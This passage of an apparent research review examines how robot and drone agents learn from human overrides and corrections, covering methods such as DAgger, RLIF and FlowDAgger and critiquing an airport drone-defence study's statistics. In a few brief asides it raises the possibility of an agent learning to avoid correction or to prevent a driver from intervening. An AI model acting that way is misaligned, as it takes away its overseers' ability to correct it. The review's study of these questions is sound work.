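*UniIntervene++* automates the most, because in routine cases the software also supplies the correction. During training, a learned scheduler chooses among three ways to control a robot arm: let the policy act, steer the arm towards a point on a recorded successful attempt, or follow a programmed plan based on where the objects seem to be. The scheduler learns which choice leads to the most reward after penalties for using help and for taking a long time. It also sets periods in which the policy must act without help, and lengthens them as the policy improves.

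People controlled the robot for only 0.77 per cent of the training steps, compared with 54.03 per cent under HIL-SERL, an earlier method in which an operator makes the routine corrections. The average success rate rose from 83.67 to 89.67 per cent. Interventions still took up 56.04 per cent of the steps, so the policy needed no less correction overall, but software made nearly all of the corrections.

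That result helps someone who wants to train a robot cheaply, but it weakens human authority over the robot because it removes most of what the human did. The scheduler steps in when it predicts that doing so will earn more reward, so nothing would lead a power-grid agent with such a scheduler to spare the hospital unless someone had included it in the reward. The human backup would also have very little recent practice.

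The systems also end a takeover in different ways:

| System | Who or what starts a takeover | How control returns to the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airport simulator, Islam and colleagues | The operator | Automatically, when no waypoints remain |
| FlowCorrect, Welte and colleagues | The operator | The agent never fully loses it, and the offset fades after release |
| PHIL, Jiang and colleagues | The operator | The operator releases the trigger after seeing the agent's next plan |
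| MoE-DAgger, Heo and colleagues | A rule that monitors the agent | It doesn't during that attempt, which the person finishes |
| *AutoIntervene* | A monitor | The monitor decides |
| *UniIntervene++* | A learned scheduler, with a human as backup | The scheduler decides |

### Why handback can go wrong

When an operator hands back control, the agent has to continue from a situation it did not create. In *Res-HIL*, the operator therefore keeps control until the robot is back in a state from which it can recover. Many robot policies also plan several actions ahead, and a plan made before the takeover may no longer make sense afterwards. The real robot arm in *I3L* discards its unfinished plans at both takeover and release, then plans again from where the human left it.

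Discarding plans doesn't help if the agent's memory is the problem. Conrad, Panda and colleagues studied this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), using a simulated drone that has to cross a 20-metre square among ten other moving aircraft. The drone detects at most the three nearest aircraft, its information is often late or missing, and its destination is visible for only 5 steps out of every 45, so the agent has to remember what it can't currently see. Without a memory, it reached its destination in only about 10 per cent of flights, even with just three other aircraft.

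The agent's memory is a list of numbers, which its network updates at every step from the previous memory and the latest observation:

new memory = F(old memory, new observation)

An override doesn't stop the updates. The agent continues to propose turns, the system ignores them, and the memory fills with observations from a flight that the agent did not choose. The observations include the drone's recent turns, but nothing in them identifies who chose those turns. When the agent regains control, it acts on that memory. (Conrad and colleagues treat the override formally as a change to the agent's actions, a model that other researchers use to study whether agents learn to avoid correction.)

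To measure the effect, the researchers simulated pairs of flights with the same starting conditions and the same random seed for the traffic. The agent flew one flight throughout, and a supervisor took over the other for one or two seconds. The researchers ran 500 pairs per condition and counted how often the uninterrupted flight succeeded while the interrupted one failed. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or in the 1.5 seconds after it, so that crashes the supervisor had set up would not count against the agent.

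Even when the supervisor overrode the agent protectively, by turning away from the nearest aircraft, about 18 per cent of pairs lost a success in this way. When it deliberately steered towards other aircraft, the figure was 25 per cent for a one-second override and 30 per cent for a two-second one. The length of the longest unbroken override mattered more than the total time. With one override of 20 steps, about 48 per cent of pairs lost a success, compared with about 30 per cent for four separate overrides of 5 steps. Three overrides of 10 steps led to a loss in only about 35 per cent, despite totalling 30 steps. The researchers think the gaps between overrides let the agent's memory partly recover.

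These rates probably overstate the net harm, because they count only the successes that an override turns into failures. Any change of course alters how the drone meets the traffic, so it can also turn a failure into a success. The rates are more useful for comparing one type of override or agent with another than for estimating how much damage overrides do overall.

An override changes both the agent's memory and the drone's position, so comparing the paired flights can't show whether memory causes the later collisions. To separate the two causes, Conrad and colleagues transplanted the agent's memory from the end of an override into the matching uninterrupted flight, keeping the drone's position and current observation the same. Later collisions rose by 4.6 per cent. The memory can therefore cause harm by itself, though the effect is fairly modest and the drone's changed path also contributes.

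The damage can also last well beyond the handback. An altered memory leads to a different turn, so the drone ends up somewhere else and makes different observations, which alter the memory again. When the researchers gave the interrupted and uninterrupted agents identical observations after the handback, the difference between their memories shrank steadily. In real flights, where each agent saw the results of its own turns, the difference shrank much more slowly.

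Wiping the agent's memory at handback made collisions more frequent, because it also erased what the agent had correctly remembered about the traffic and its destination. Hiding or freezing the observations during the override didn't reliably help either.

Telling the agent about the override did help. Conrad and colleagues added the agent's last proposed turn and a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced it as inputs. They tried three network designs that process these inputs separately from information about the surroundings, at least at first. All the agents, including the standard one used for comparison, trained with random overrides. In the scheduled tests, the standard agent had a later collision rate of 0.15 and lost a success in 0.23 of pairs. For the new designs, these rates were 0.04 to 0.06 and 0.07 to 0.14. The strongest design cut later collisions by 74 per cent and override-caused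 mission failures by 69 per cent.

Both percentages are relative to the standard agent with a memory under the same overrides, so they don't mean that 74 per cent of all collisions disappeared or that the new agent outperformed a human pilot by that much. There were about 11 fewer later collisions and 16 fewer lost missions per 100 pairs. The new designs performed no worse in uninterrupted flights.

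Scripts, not people, made most of the overrides. Besides the protective and hostile supervisors, one script flew straight ahead, as a drone might after losing its radio link. In a more realistic test, a script took control whenever another aircraft came within 2 metres and handed it back once all of them were more than 3 metres away. When the script took over every time, the best new design lost a success in about 24 per cent of pairs, but another new design lost one in about 47 per cent, little better than the standard agent. The flag's benefit evidently depends on how the network uses it.

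The only human test had one operator, who flew 40 episodes with each design and intervened once per episode, either to avoid a collision or to redirect the drone towards its destination. A success became a failure in about 65 per cent of episodes with the standard agent and 21 to 25 per cent with the new designs. This large difference favours the new designs, but the operator chose when to intervene, for how long and how to steer, so the overrides were not the same for each design. One person also can't represent operators in general.

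The airport agents largely avoid the memory problem because their input covers only three time steps, so two steps after a handback it no longer includes any of the operator's flying. A drone that had to keep track of an intruder after losing sight of it would need a longer memory, which would expose it to the problem. There is still a risk that an override can leave a drone in an unfamiliar place, and Islam and colleagues did not measure how well their agents fly from such places.

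## How does an agent learn from corrections?

An agent that flies badly from unfamiliar places needs examples of how to fly from them. Corrections provide many more of these examples than demonstrations do, because the agent gets into trouble by itself and a person then shows it how to recover. A person who demonstrates a task well seldom gets into trouble, so demonstrations contain few such examples.

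Suppose an expert flies the airport drones through 500 attacks, and an agent trains to copy the expert's turn in every recorded situation. The agent usually copies correctly, but at some point it turns left where the expert would have turned right, which puts the drone slightly off every recorded course. The agent has no example to copy there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the drone further off course. Researchers call this mismatch between the situations in training and the situations in use *distribution shift*.

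### The error argument behind DAgger

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) worked out how fast an agent's mistakes can add up, and how much it helps if an expert also advises the agent in the situations it reaches on its own. They called their method DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

Take an agent that only copies. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, depending on how badly it goes. Let ε be the average probability that the agent's action differs from the expert's in the situations that the expert meets. Then:

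agent's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

The agent would disagree with the expert Tε times on average along the expert's path. In the worst case, a disagreement takes the agent to a state from which it never recovers, and it incurs the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the agent disagrees about once in ten runs. Each disagreement can increase the total loss by up to 100, so the average extra loss is at most 10 per run. If the task is twice as long, the limit quadruples to 40.

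DAgger works in rounds:

1. The expert does the task, and the agent trains to copy the recording.
2. The agent does the task, and the system records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The system adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and goes back to step 2.

Now ε measures disagreements in the situations that the agent itself meets. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound becomes:

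agent's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε

To see where u comes from, suppose the agent flies the first 40 steps of a run and the expert flies the other 60. If the agent instead flies 41 steps and the expert 59, the only difference is who chooses the action at step 41. The cost stays the same if they agree on that action and rises by at most u if they disagree. Moving the expert's takeover from the start of the run to the end, one step at a time, therefore adds at most u for each disagreement.

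If the expert could recover from any mistake at a cost of 5, the extra cost in the example would be at most 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5, compared with 10 for copying. Doubling the length of the task would only double it, to 1. (The full theorem for DAgger also adds a constant that doesn't grow with T.)

The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the limit is 10 again. This could happen at the airport, where a drone that falls behind the intruder may never catch up. Another drone can make up for the mistake early in an attack, but later there may be no way to recover.

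Comparing 10 with 0.5 also assumes that ε is the same in both cases. An agent trained with DAgger has to match the expert in a wider and messier range of situations, so its ε may well be higher. It would have to be twenty times higher, at 0.02, to cancel the advantage in this example. Both figures are upper limits, so an agent that only copies the expert could do much better than 10. The guarantee for DAgger also requires many rounds, plenty of data in each, and a condition on the training loss (strong convexity) that neural networks generally don't satisfy.

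DAgger, as Ross and colleagues designed it, also demands more of the expert than policy correction does, because the expert has to supply an action for every situation the agent visited. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is often unnatural in fast tasks such as driving. Later versions let a person watch the agent and take over instead, which Luo and colleagues say preserves the essential idea and the error bound. However, an operator who doesn't step in provides no example, so the agent learns nothing from mistakes the operator misses.

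Experiments as well as theory support learning from corrections. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game, where the expert was a human, and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, trained a simulated drone to avoid collisions and land. The drone learned faster and from less data with demonstrations and interventions together than with standard supervised learning.

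### How the airport agents learned

DAgger guarantees performance only relative to the expert's, so an agent that copies a mediocre operator will probably be mediocre. This would have been a problem at the airport, where the participants won fewer attacks than the trained agents did. Islam and colleagues instead used a method from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), which adds recordings of a person's actions to ordinary reinforcement learning, so the agent can learn from those actions while still learning from rewards.

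Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the *loss*, which measures how far its action values are from where they should be. The full loss has four terms:

J = J₁ + λ₁Jₙ + λ₂J_E + λ₃J_L2

The λs set how much each term counts. J₁ is the *one-step loss*, the squared difference between an action's current value and a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the network values a left turn at 0.62 and the target is 0.396, the loss is about 0.05. One network picks the best next action and another estimates its value, because a single network doing both tends to overestimate values.

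Jₙ is the *n-step loss*, which makes the same comparison over a longer stretch. Its target is:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ,a)

Here sₙ is the state after n steps. Suppose an operator turns a drone right and it catches the intruder on the tenth step. One-step updates pass the value of the catch back one step at a time, over nine steps, before it reaches the right turn. Setting n to 10 gives the right turn a target of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, immediately.

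J_E is the *margin loss*, the only term that tells the agent to prefer what the person did:

J_E = max [Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)] − Q(s,a_E)

a_E is the person's action. The function l is 0 for that action and equal to a fixed margin for every other. Suppose the network values left at 0.6 and right at 0.5, the operator chooses right, and the margin is 0.8. Left scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and right scores 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. The larger is 1.4, so the loss is 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. It falls to zero only when the value of right exceeds the value of left by at least 0.8. As *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) explains, this term applies only to recorded demonstrations, while the others also apply to the agent's own experience.

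The last term, J_L2, penalises large network weights to keep the network from memorising a small set of recordings. Islam and colleagues set this term's coefficient to zero.

It is less clear whether they used the margin loss. *Human-AI interactions in real-world complex environments using a comprehensive reinforcement learning framework*, a 2023 workshop paper by Islam, Das and colleagues on an earlier stage of the project, states that this loss failed to improve learning in initial experiments and that they dropped it. The later preprint omits this statement and gives a margin of 0.8, a range of weights that the researchers tried for the term, and the full four-term equation. These details are poor evidence that they used the loss, because the workshop paper includes them too. Both papers name only the one-step and n-step losses when listing those applied in training. The researchers therefore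 probably left the margin loss out of the final experiments, though the workshop paper can't settle this for the agents trained on corrections, because those experiments came later.

A margin of 0.8 may have been too large. Returns in this simulator lie between −1 and 1, leaving aside the small reward for closing the gap, and a drone that turns the wrong way for one time step can usually turn back on the next. The true difference in value between turning left and turning right is therefore probably tiny in most situations, so the margin loss would have pushed the values far from what the other loss terms required.

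Without the margin loss, the agent learns only from the results of the operator's actions, and nothing else trains it to prefer them. This can weaken human authority when the operator's choice earns a lower return. Suppose the drones could catch the intruder on step 60, over a car park with people in it, but the operator holds them back and they catch it over open ground on step 90. Ignoring the small reward again, the return from the start is 0.99⁵⁹, or about 0.55, for the early catch and 0.99⁸⁹, or about 0.41, for the late one. An agent trained only on these rewards would learn to prefer the early catch. The margin loss would at least push it towards the operator's choice.

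### Whose policy changed?

Eleven participants overrode a trained agent. Islam and colleagues saved 500 of the resulting episodes and used them to train new agents from scratch. They call this "online policy correction", but only the overrides happened online. The agents that participants corrected did not learn from the corrections, so no participant saw an agent improve in response.

DAgger's argument therefore applies only loosely, because it concerns an agent that receives advice on its own path over many rounds. The new agents received one batch of advice about an older agent's path. The recordings would still have been useful if the new agents tended to run into the same kinds of problems as the older one.

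The researchers also had to convert the operator's recorded destinations into turns, the only actions an agent can take. The conversion loses the operator's purpose. If the operator sends a drone wide to cut off an intruder, the new agent gets a series of turns and the distances at each step, with no information about the destination.

For each update, the training program drew a batch of 64 examples, 30 per cent from the recordings and 70 per cent from the new agent's own experience. Fixing the share keeps the recordings from becoming rare in the batches as the agent's own experience accumulates. The exact share doesn't seem to matter much. Islam and colleagues found no significant difference between 30, 50 and 70 per cent, although they tested this with recordings of a trained agent in a simpler scenario, not with corrections.

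The new agents learned faster from corrections than from full demonstrations by people or by agents, and Islam and colleagues think this is because the corrected recordings were more varied. Each set of recordings contained 500 winning episodes, but the corrected set covered 4,116 more distinct points than the agent's demonstrations and 2,761 more than the human ones. Its entropy, a measure of how widely the recordings were spread, was more than 10 per cent higher.

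This fits the idea that corrections add situations that demonstrations miss, but it doesn't establish it. Covering more of the map doesn't necessarily mean covering more of the agent's mistakes, and the researchers didn't compare datasets with equal coverage. They also kept only episodes that the defenders won, to ensure quality. This removed corrections that came too late or made things worse, which an agent that learns from results could also have used.

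### What current robots take from an override

Newer systems often let the robot learn while the person is still there, and they use each override in more than one way. *Res-HIL* starts with a policy trained on 20 demonstrations and then leaves it unchanged. A second network learns what to add to its actions:

robot's action = original policy's action + learned addition

The addition starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves as it did before. When the operator overrides it, the system works out which addition would have produced the operator's movement. If the original policy would move the gripper 4 millimetres left and the operator moves it 1 millimetre right, the target addition is 5 millimetres right.

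Overrides make up a small share of the robot's experience, so *Res-HIL* keeps demonstrations and human corrections in a separate store, or *buffer*, and draws half of every training batch from it. If people controlled the robot for 2 per cent of the time, a batch of 64 steps would contain 32 human actions, instead of the one or two it would contain if drawn at random from all the robot's experience.

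The system also treats an override as a sign that the robot had already gone wrong. It subtracts 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 from the rewards for the three actions before the override, starting with the most recent. These penalties are small next to the reward of 10 for completing the task, but they helped. On an easy task, putting a peg in a hole, the full system reached 100 per cent success in 8 minutes. Without the penalties it reached 92 per cent after 30 minutes, and without the instruction to imitate the human it reached only 20 per cent.

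That last result is the opposite of what Islam and colleagues found with the margin loss. One possible reason is that the airport agents received a small reward at every step for approaching the intruder, while the robot received its task reward only at the end, so the robot had little else to guide it. The operators may also have differed in skill.

Across five tasks, *Res-HIL* reached success rates of 88 to 100 per cent, compared with 28 to 70 per cent for the original policies. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded 60 to 92 per cent of the time. Recording the 100 demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes, depending on the task. *Res-HIL* took a similar amount of human time, since it needed 20 demonstrations and then up to 45 minutes of training with a person watching. Some of the improvement may have come from the robot's own practice.

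To judge where human corrections are consistent, BEE, the system by Zhao and colleagues, trains a separate model to predict how a human would correct a proposed action, and how much such corrections vary at each joint of the robot's arm. The policy then has to keep this quantity low:

average over joints of (policy's action − predicted correction)² / σ²

Here σ is the predicted spread of the corrections at that joint. If the policy is 0.2 away from the predicted correction at two joints, and σ is 0.1 at the first and 0.3 at the second, the first contributes 4 and the second only 0.44, so the policy is freer to deviate at the second joint. In the phone-charging task, the spread of human corrections differed about threefold between joints.

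With limited training data, BEE succeeded in an average of 91.2 per cent of trials across four tasks, compared with 57.5 per cent for a method that made no such distinctions. On phone charging, the other method came close to BEE once it had about three times as much data. When Zhao and colleagues applied DAgger to the same task, copying the corrections reduced the original policy's success rate from 90 to 63.3 per cent.

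This finding shows that adding human corrections to a good policy can make it worse. It doesn't contradict Ross and colleagues, whose bound is useful only if the agent can match the expert closely. If people correct the same situation in different ways, no policy can match them all, and ε stays high.

BEE's solution has its own drawback. Corrections can vary because people are imprecise or because they have reasons the machine can't detect. A power-grid operator might override a proposed power cut one night because a hospital had telephoned, then allow the same cut on another night. A model without access to the call would treat the difference as noise and give the policy more freedom in the decision where the operator's judgement mattered.

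Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlowDAgger*, also leave the original policy unchanged, but they control it through its input. Many recent robot policies turn random noise into a movement, so different noise produces different movements in the same situation. Suppose a noise value of 0.3 makes the gripper go left and 0.7 makes it go right. If the operator moves it right, FlowDAgger works backwards to find the 0.7, then trains a small network to supply 0.7 in that situation. (Real noise inputs have many dimensions, and the system recovers them by reversing the policy's calculation step by step.)

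After ten episodes with corrections, FlowDAgger raised a two-armed robot's success at packing a toolbox from 13 to 80 per cent, in 30 trials. Retraining the whole policy on demonstrations raised it to 63 per cent. FlowDAgger also did less damage to other skills. After a simulated robot was trained to hammer, its average success on five other tasks fell from 96 to 88 per cent with FlowDAgger and to 2 per cent with full retraining. This would matter in an operation, where correcting one mistake shouldn't cause several others. However, even with FlowDAgger, success at pushing an object, one of the five tasks, fell from 96 to 56 per cent.

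The small network can only choose among movements that the original policy can produce. If the right correction is outside that range, the robot learns the closest movement within it. But the operator would see their own movement during the override, so they might reasonably expect the robot to repeat it.

How the person gives the correction also affects learning. In *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026), the operator pushes the robot arm by hand, and the system applies the policy's own limits on speed and acceleration before it records the movement. The recording therefore contains only movements the policy could have made. With the same controller, hand guidance required 34 to 64 per cent fewer interventions during training than a 3D mouse. However, a single trained operator made all the corrections, and the researchers repeated only one of the four tasks.

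### When the operator's correction is poor

RLIF, the method by Luo and colleagues, is for people who can tell that something is wrong but may not know the best response. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, but it would be better to avoid the situation altogether.

RLIF therefore ignores whether the driver's action was a good one and uses the fact that the driver intervened. The action just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the rest. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that leads to the penalised one ten steps later has a value of about −0.90, so the car can learn to slow down well before the driver would have touched the brakes. (Whether an agent trained like this might also learn to prevent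 the driver from intervening is a separate question.)

Luo and colleagues report that RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best versions of DAgger, with a larger advantage when the experts were worse. They tested it on simulated robots and on a real robot with a human operator. Some of the simulated experts acted badly but judged the agent's actions with a separate and possibly much better estimate, an advantage that real people may lack. These experts intervened with high probability when, by that estimate, their own action was better than the agent's by a set amount. This is close to what RLIF requires, that people intervene mostly when the agent is doing badly.

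A poor correction has different effects under the different methods:

| Method | What the agent learns from | Effect of a poor action by the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAgger, Ross and colleagues | The operator's action | The agent copies it |
| Deep Q-learning with the margin loss | The operator's action and its results | The agent is pushed towards it, but bad results push back |
| Deep Q-learning without the margin loss | The results | The agent can learn to avoid it, if the recording stays in the data |
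| *Res-HIL* | The action, its results and the timing | The agent copies it unless the rewards outweigh it |
| BEE, Zhao and colleagues | The usual correction and how much it varies | Scattered errors have little effect, but consistent ones remain |
| FlowDAgger, Murray and colleagues | The noise that would produce the action | The agent copies it as closely as the original policy allows |
| RLIF, Luo and colleagues | The timing | Little direct effect, but badly timed overrides mislead the agent |

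RLIF's reliance on timing would be a problem at the airport. An operator watching one drone may miss another's mistake. The missed mistake gets a reward of 0, the same as a good action, so the agent can't tell whether the operator approved of the action or wasn't watching.

An operator can also be right to override the agent when the agent couldn't have recognised a mistake. If the operator calls the drones away from a police patrol, RLIF penalises the turn that took them towards it. The agent can't tell a patrol from an intruder, so the penalty lowers the value it assigns to approaching either. Training on that correction would therefore make the agent slower to approach a real attacker.

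## Is correcting an agent better than controlling everything by hand?

Islam and colleagues claim that correction takes less effort than steering every drone by hand, produces better training data, and wins more attacks. These claims need separate evidence, because an operator might find correction easier and still lose more attacks, and exhausting work could still produce excellent training data. The airport study has fairly good evidence about training data, weaker evidence about effort, and almost none about winning.

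### How the study worked

The researchers advertised on mailing lists for computing science students at the University of Alberta and for partner organisations. Thirty people consented, but only eleven both flew the drones and completed the survey. About 90 per cent of those who answered were familiar with AI and games, and about 80 per cent had no experience of drone control or defence. (The published ages run from 18 to 50 with a standard deviation of 6.42 years. They can't all describe these eleven people, because a single 50-year-old among them would push the standard deviation above 7. The background figures may therefore cover a somewhat different group.)

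After watching instruction videos, each participant went through the same sequence:

1. They steered all five drones by hand for 30 to 40 attacks.
2. They rated the workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire with six scales.
3. They corrected trained agents for another 30 to 40 attacks.
4. They rated the workload again.

Each round of attacks took 30 to 40 minutes, or about a minute per attack. Steering "by hand" meant placing waypoints on the map, as in a takeover, but for all five drones, which is laborious. Assigning each drone a target instead, which the platform allows, might have made full control easier and improved the operator's results.

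In the simple scenario, the intruder passes through three fixed points 200 metres apart. In the complex scenario, it passes through one point that the simulator picks at random inside a circle with a 200-metre radius, so the defenders can't rely on a known route. Participants corrected agents only in the complex scenario. The simple one dates from an earlier stage of the project, when Islam and colleagues ran a pilot with seven people and no corrections.

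### How people and agents did separately

The researchers measured success as the share of attacks that the defenders won. They tested each agent's policy on 30 attacks after every 100 training episodes and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Who flew the drones | Simple scenario | Complex scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules | 60% | 53% |
| People steering all five drones | 62% | 64% |
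| Agents trained without recordings | About 90% | About 80% |
| People correcting trained agents | Not tested | Not reported |

In the pilot study, the hand-written rules sent the closest drone at the intruder to neutralise it once it was in range. People did better than the rules in the complex scenario, but the trained agents beat both.

From the simple to the complex scenario, the agents' success rate fell by about 10 percentage points and the rules' by 7, while people's rose by 2. People might cope better with unpredictability, which would support keeping them involved. But practice could also explain the difference, and Islam and colleagues suggest that people improved by playing more. The standard deviation of people's success rates also fell, from 17 points to 7, as one would expect if the weaker players were catching up.

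The gap between people and agents is weak evidence of what a professional could do. The agents had trained for 3,500 episodes by the time they reached 80 per cent, while most of the people had never controlled a drone. A trained air-defence operator might do much better than 64 per cent.

The agents' success rate is also uncertain. A table of final results in Islam's thesis lists 74.18 per cent, with the same standard deviation, for agents trained without recordings in both the simple and complex scenarios. The text gives about 90 per cent for the simple scenario and about 80 per cent for the complex one. At least one entry in the table is probably a copying error. If 74 per cent is right for the complex scenario, the agents' lead over people was about 10 percentage points rather than 16.

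### Were corrections better training data?

The researchers compared the new agents trained on the 500 corrected episodes with agents trained without recordings and agents trained on 500 winning episodes flown by people or by a trained agent. All the agents trained in the complex scenario and then flew their test attacks without human help. The results are therefore evidence of how well corrections teach an agent, but they don't measure how well an operator and an agent defend the airport together.

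Agents that learned from corrections passed 80 per cent success within 1,000 training episodes. Agents without recordings took 5,000 or more. The final success rates in Islam's thesis also favour corrections:

| Recordings used in training | Final success rate | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.2% | 9.8 |
| 500 episodes flown by people | 83.8% | 2.2 |
| 500 episodes flown by a trained agent | 86.2% | 9.0 |
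| 500 episodes of people correcting a trained agent | 95.3% | 3.5 |

The gain of 21 points over training without recordings may be overstated because it relies on the doubtful figure in the first row. Elsewhere the researchers report a gain of 10 points. The comparison with 500 full demonstrations avoids this problem, and corrections led by 9 to 12 points there.

The researchers checked the differences with the Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every result in one group with every result in the other and counts how often each group has the higher one, with a tie counting as half. With five training runs in each group, there are 25 pairings. Corrections had the higher result in all 25 pairings with human demonstrations and in 23 of the 25 with the agent's demonstrations. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of recording were equally good. It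 was 0.011 for the first comparison and 0.036 for the second, both below the usual threshold of 0.05.

These are the tests from the thesis. The preprint's tests gave much smaller p-values, apparently because they counted many points along the same learning curves as separate results. One of the preprint's U values is 2,050.5, but comparing five runs with five can't produce a U above 25. The advantage of corrections held in the stricter tests. Ordinary human demonstrations still sped up learning, but agents that used them no longer ended up significantly better than agents without recordings (p = 0.673).

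However, all five training runs used the same 500 corrected episodes. Repeating the training rules out a lucky run, but it can't show that another group of operators would produce equally useful recordings.

The saving in training time is also smaller than it looks, because someone has to train the first agent before anyone can correct it. If that took about 3,500 episodes, the 500 corrected episodes and the new agent's 1,000 bring the total to 5,000, about what an agent without recordings needed to pass 80 per cent. The main benefit is probably the higher final success rate. The researchers might have avoided the new agent's 1,000 episodes by training the original agent further on the corrected episodes, but they didn't try this.

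Islam and colleagues attribute the advantage to the greater variety of the corrected flights. In their maps of the winning episodes, people's flights overlap rather little with the trained agent's, and the corrected flights cover the important areas of both. In the preprint, they report that the corrected flights had over 10 per cent more entropy, a measure of how widely they were spread, but in the thesis the figure is over 20 per cent.

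This explanation is plausible, but simply mixing human and agent episodes might have worked as well. If the benefit comes from covering both areas, 250 episodes flown by people and 250 flown by an agent should provide much of it without any correction. The researchers tried a mixture only in the simple scenario, with 500 human and 2,000 agent episodes. Agents trained on it reached 96.0 per cent, against 91.0 per cent for agents trained on 2,500 agent episodes alone, but the difference wasn't significant. Without a mixed set in the complex scenario, it isn't clear whether correction itself made the recordings better or whether any combination of human and agent flying would have done so.

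Practice may also have contributed. Participants made the corrections after steering the drones through at least 30 attacks, so the corrections came from more experienced people than the full demonstrations did.

There is also the question of cost. Eleven people correcting agents for 30 to 40 minutes each adds up to roughly six or seven hours of human time. An agent can record its own flights in a simulator for almost nothing. In the simple scenario, doubling the number of agent recordings from 2,500 to 5,000 improved the final result, and doubling it again to 10,000 improved it further. Five hundred corrections might still beat 10,000 agent recordings, but a developer deciding how to spend a budget would want to see that comparison. (With real drones the calculation changes, because every recorded flight is expensive.)

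Related work by Arabneydi and colleagues gives some support to the idea that partial help is better than constant instruction. When they trained agents with advice 10 per cent of the time, then 20 per cent, success improved and varied less from run to run. Agents given advice 100 per cent of the time only imitated it and did badly on new attacks, which the researchers attributed to the agents having had no chance to explore. But the advice came from programs standing in for a human, so these results can't confirm that people's corrections are especially useful.

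### Did correction take less effort?

Participants scored each round from 1 to 21 on each NASA-TLX scale. The researchers again used the Mann-Whitney test to compare the eleven scores for full control with the eleven for correction. There are 121 possible pairings between the two sets, so a U of 60.5 would mean no difference.

| Scale | U, out of 121 | Share of pairings | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
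| Mental demand | 113 | 93% | 0.0006 |
| Frustration | 109.5 | 90% | 0.0014 |
| Effort | 106.5 | 88% | 0.0026 |
| Performance | 100 | 83% | 0.0098 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 91.5 | 76% | 0.0430 |
| Physical demand | 69.5 | 57% | 0.5711 |

If one participant's mental demand score for full control and one participant's score for correction were picked at random, the full control score would be higher about 93 times in 100. This difference is very consistent but not necessarily large, because U counts only which score is higher, so 12 against 11 counts as much as 20 against 2.

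Physical demand barely differed, which makes sense because participants sat at a computer and clicked a mouse in both rounds. The other five differences are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. But running six tests raises the risk that at least one result is a coincidence. A common precaution is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.008 here. The differences in mental demand, frustration and effort remain significant at this stricter threshold, while performance narrowly misses it and time pressure misses it by a wide margin.

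The "performance" scale measures how successful people think they were, not how many attacks they won. The original NASA-TLX runs this scale from perfect to failure, so a low score is good, whereas Islam and colleagues describe sliders that all run from "very low" to "very high". They report that people rated themselves as more successful when correcting. The U value can't confirm this because it doesn't show which end of the scale meant success.

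#### The choice of test

The Mann-Whitney test is meant for two separate groups, but here the same eleven people gave both sets of scores. A better test would compare each person's two scores. Ignoring the pairing usually makes a real difference harder to detect. Suppose one participant scores full control 18 and correction 14, and another scores them 8 and 4. Both found correction easier by four points, but the Mann-Whitney test also compares the first person's 14 for correction with the second person's 8 for full control, and counts that as evidence that correction is harder.

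So the wrong test probably didn't create the result. The value of 113 also means that at most three of the eleven people can have found correction more mentally demanding than full control. Only 8 of the 121 pairings favoured full control. If two people each found correction more demanding, their own two pairings favour full control, and so must at least one of the two pairings between them. Three such people therefore account for at least 6 pairings, and four would account for at least 10, more than the 8 observed.

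The researchers could settle the matter by publishing each person's two scores. If all eleven rated correction easier, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.001. If three rated it harder, the result might not be significant.

#### The wording of the questions

A more serious problem is that the scores from the two rounds may not measure the same thing. The researchers changed the questions to help people compare the rounds, so the first one reads, "How mentally demanding was the task compared to the previous round?" In the first round, participants had no previous round to compare with, unless they thought back to an earlier session with the simple scenario. They presumably rated how demanding the task was in itself. In the second round, they could follow the wording and compare the task with the first round.

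Imagine a participant who finds both rounds equally hard. After the first, they give a score of 16 because steering five drones is hard work. After the second, they give 11, the middle of the slider, because it was about the same as before. Their scores would then show a drop of 5 points with no change in workload. If most participants read the questions this way, the wording alone could produce much of the difference in the table. (The appendix lists only five of the six questions. The one on frustration is missing, so it isn't clear how the researchers worded it.)

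The second set of scores can still be useful. A participant who followed the wording and gave a 5 was directly reporting that correction was less demanding than full control. The average score for correction would therefore be informative by itself if it was clearly below the middle of the scale. But it makes no sense to subtract it from the score for full control.

#### The order of the rounds

Everyone steered by hand first and corrected agents second. By the second round, participants knew the map, the controls and how intruders behave, so steering by hand again might also have felt easier than it did the first time. Islam and colleagues had already reported from the pilot that people need time to learn the game. They planned a practice period before the recordings, but the published procedure for the later study lists only videos.

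Tiredness would have the opposite effect, making the second round feel harder, so the order doesn't necessarily exaggerate the benefit of correction. Researchers usually have half of the participants start with correction so that they can separate the effect of the method from that of the order. Doing this with eleven people would have required nothing extra.

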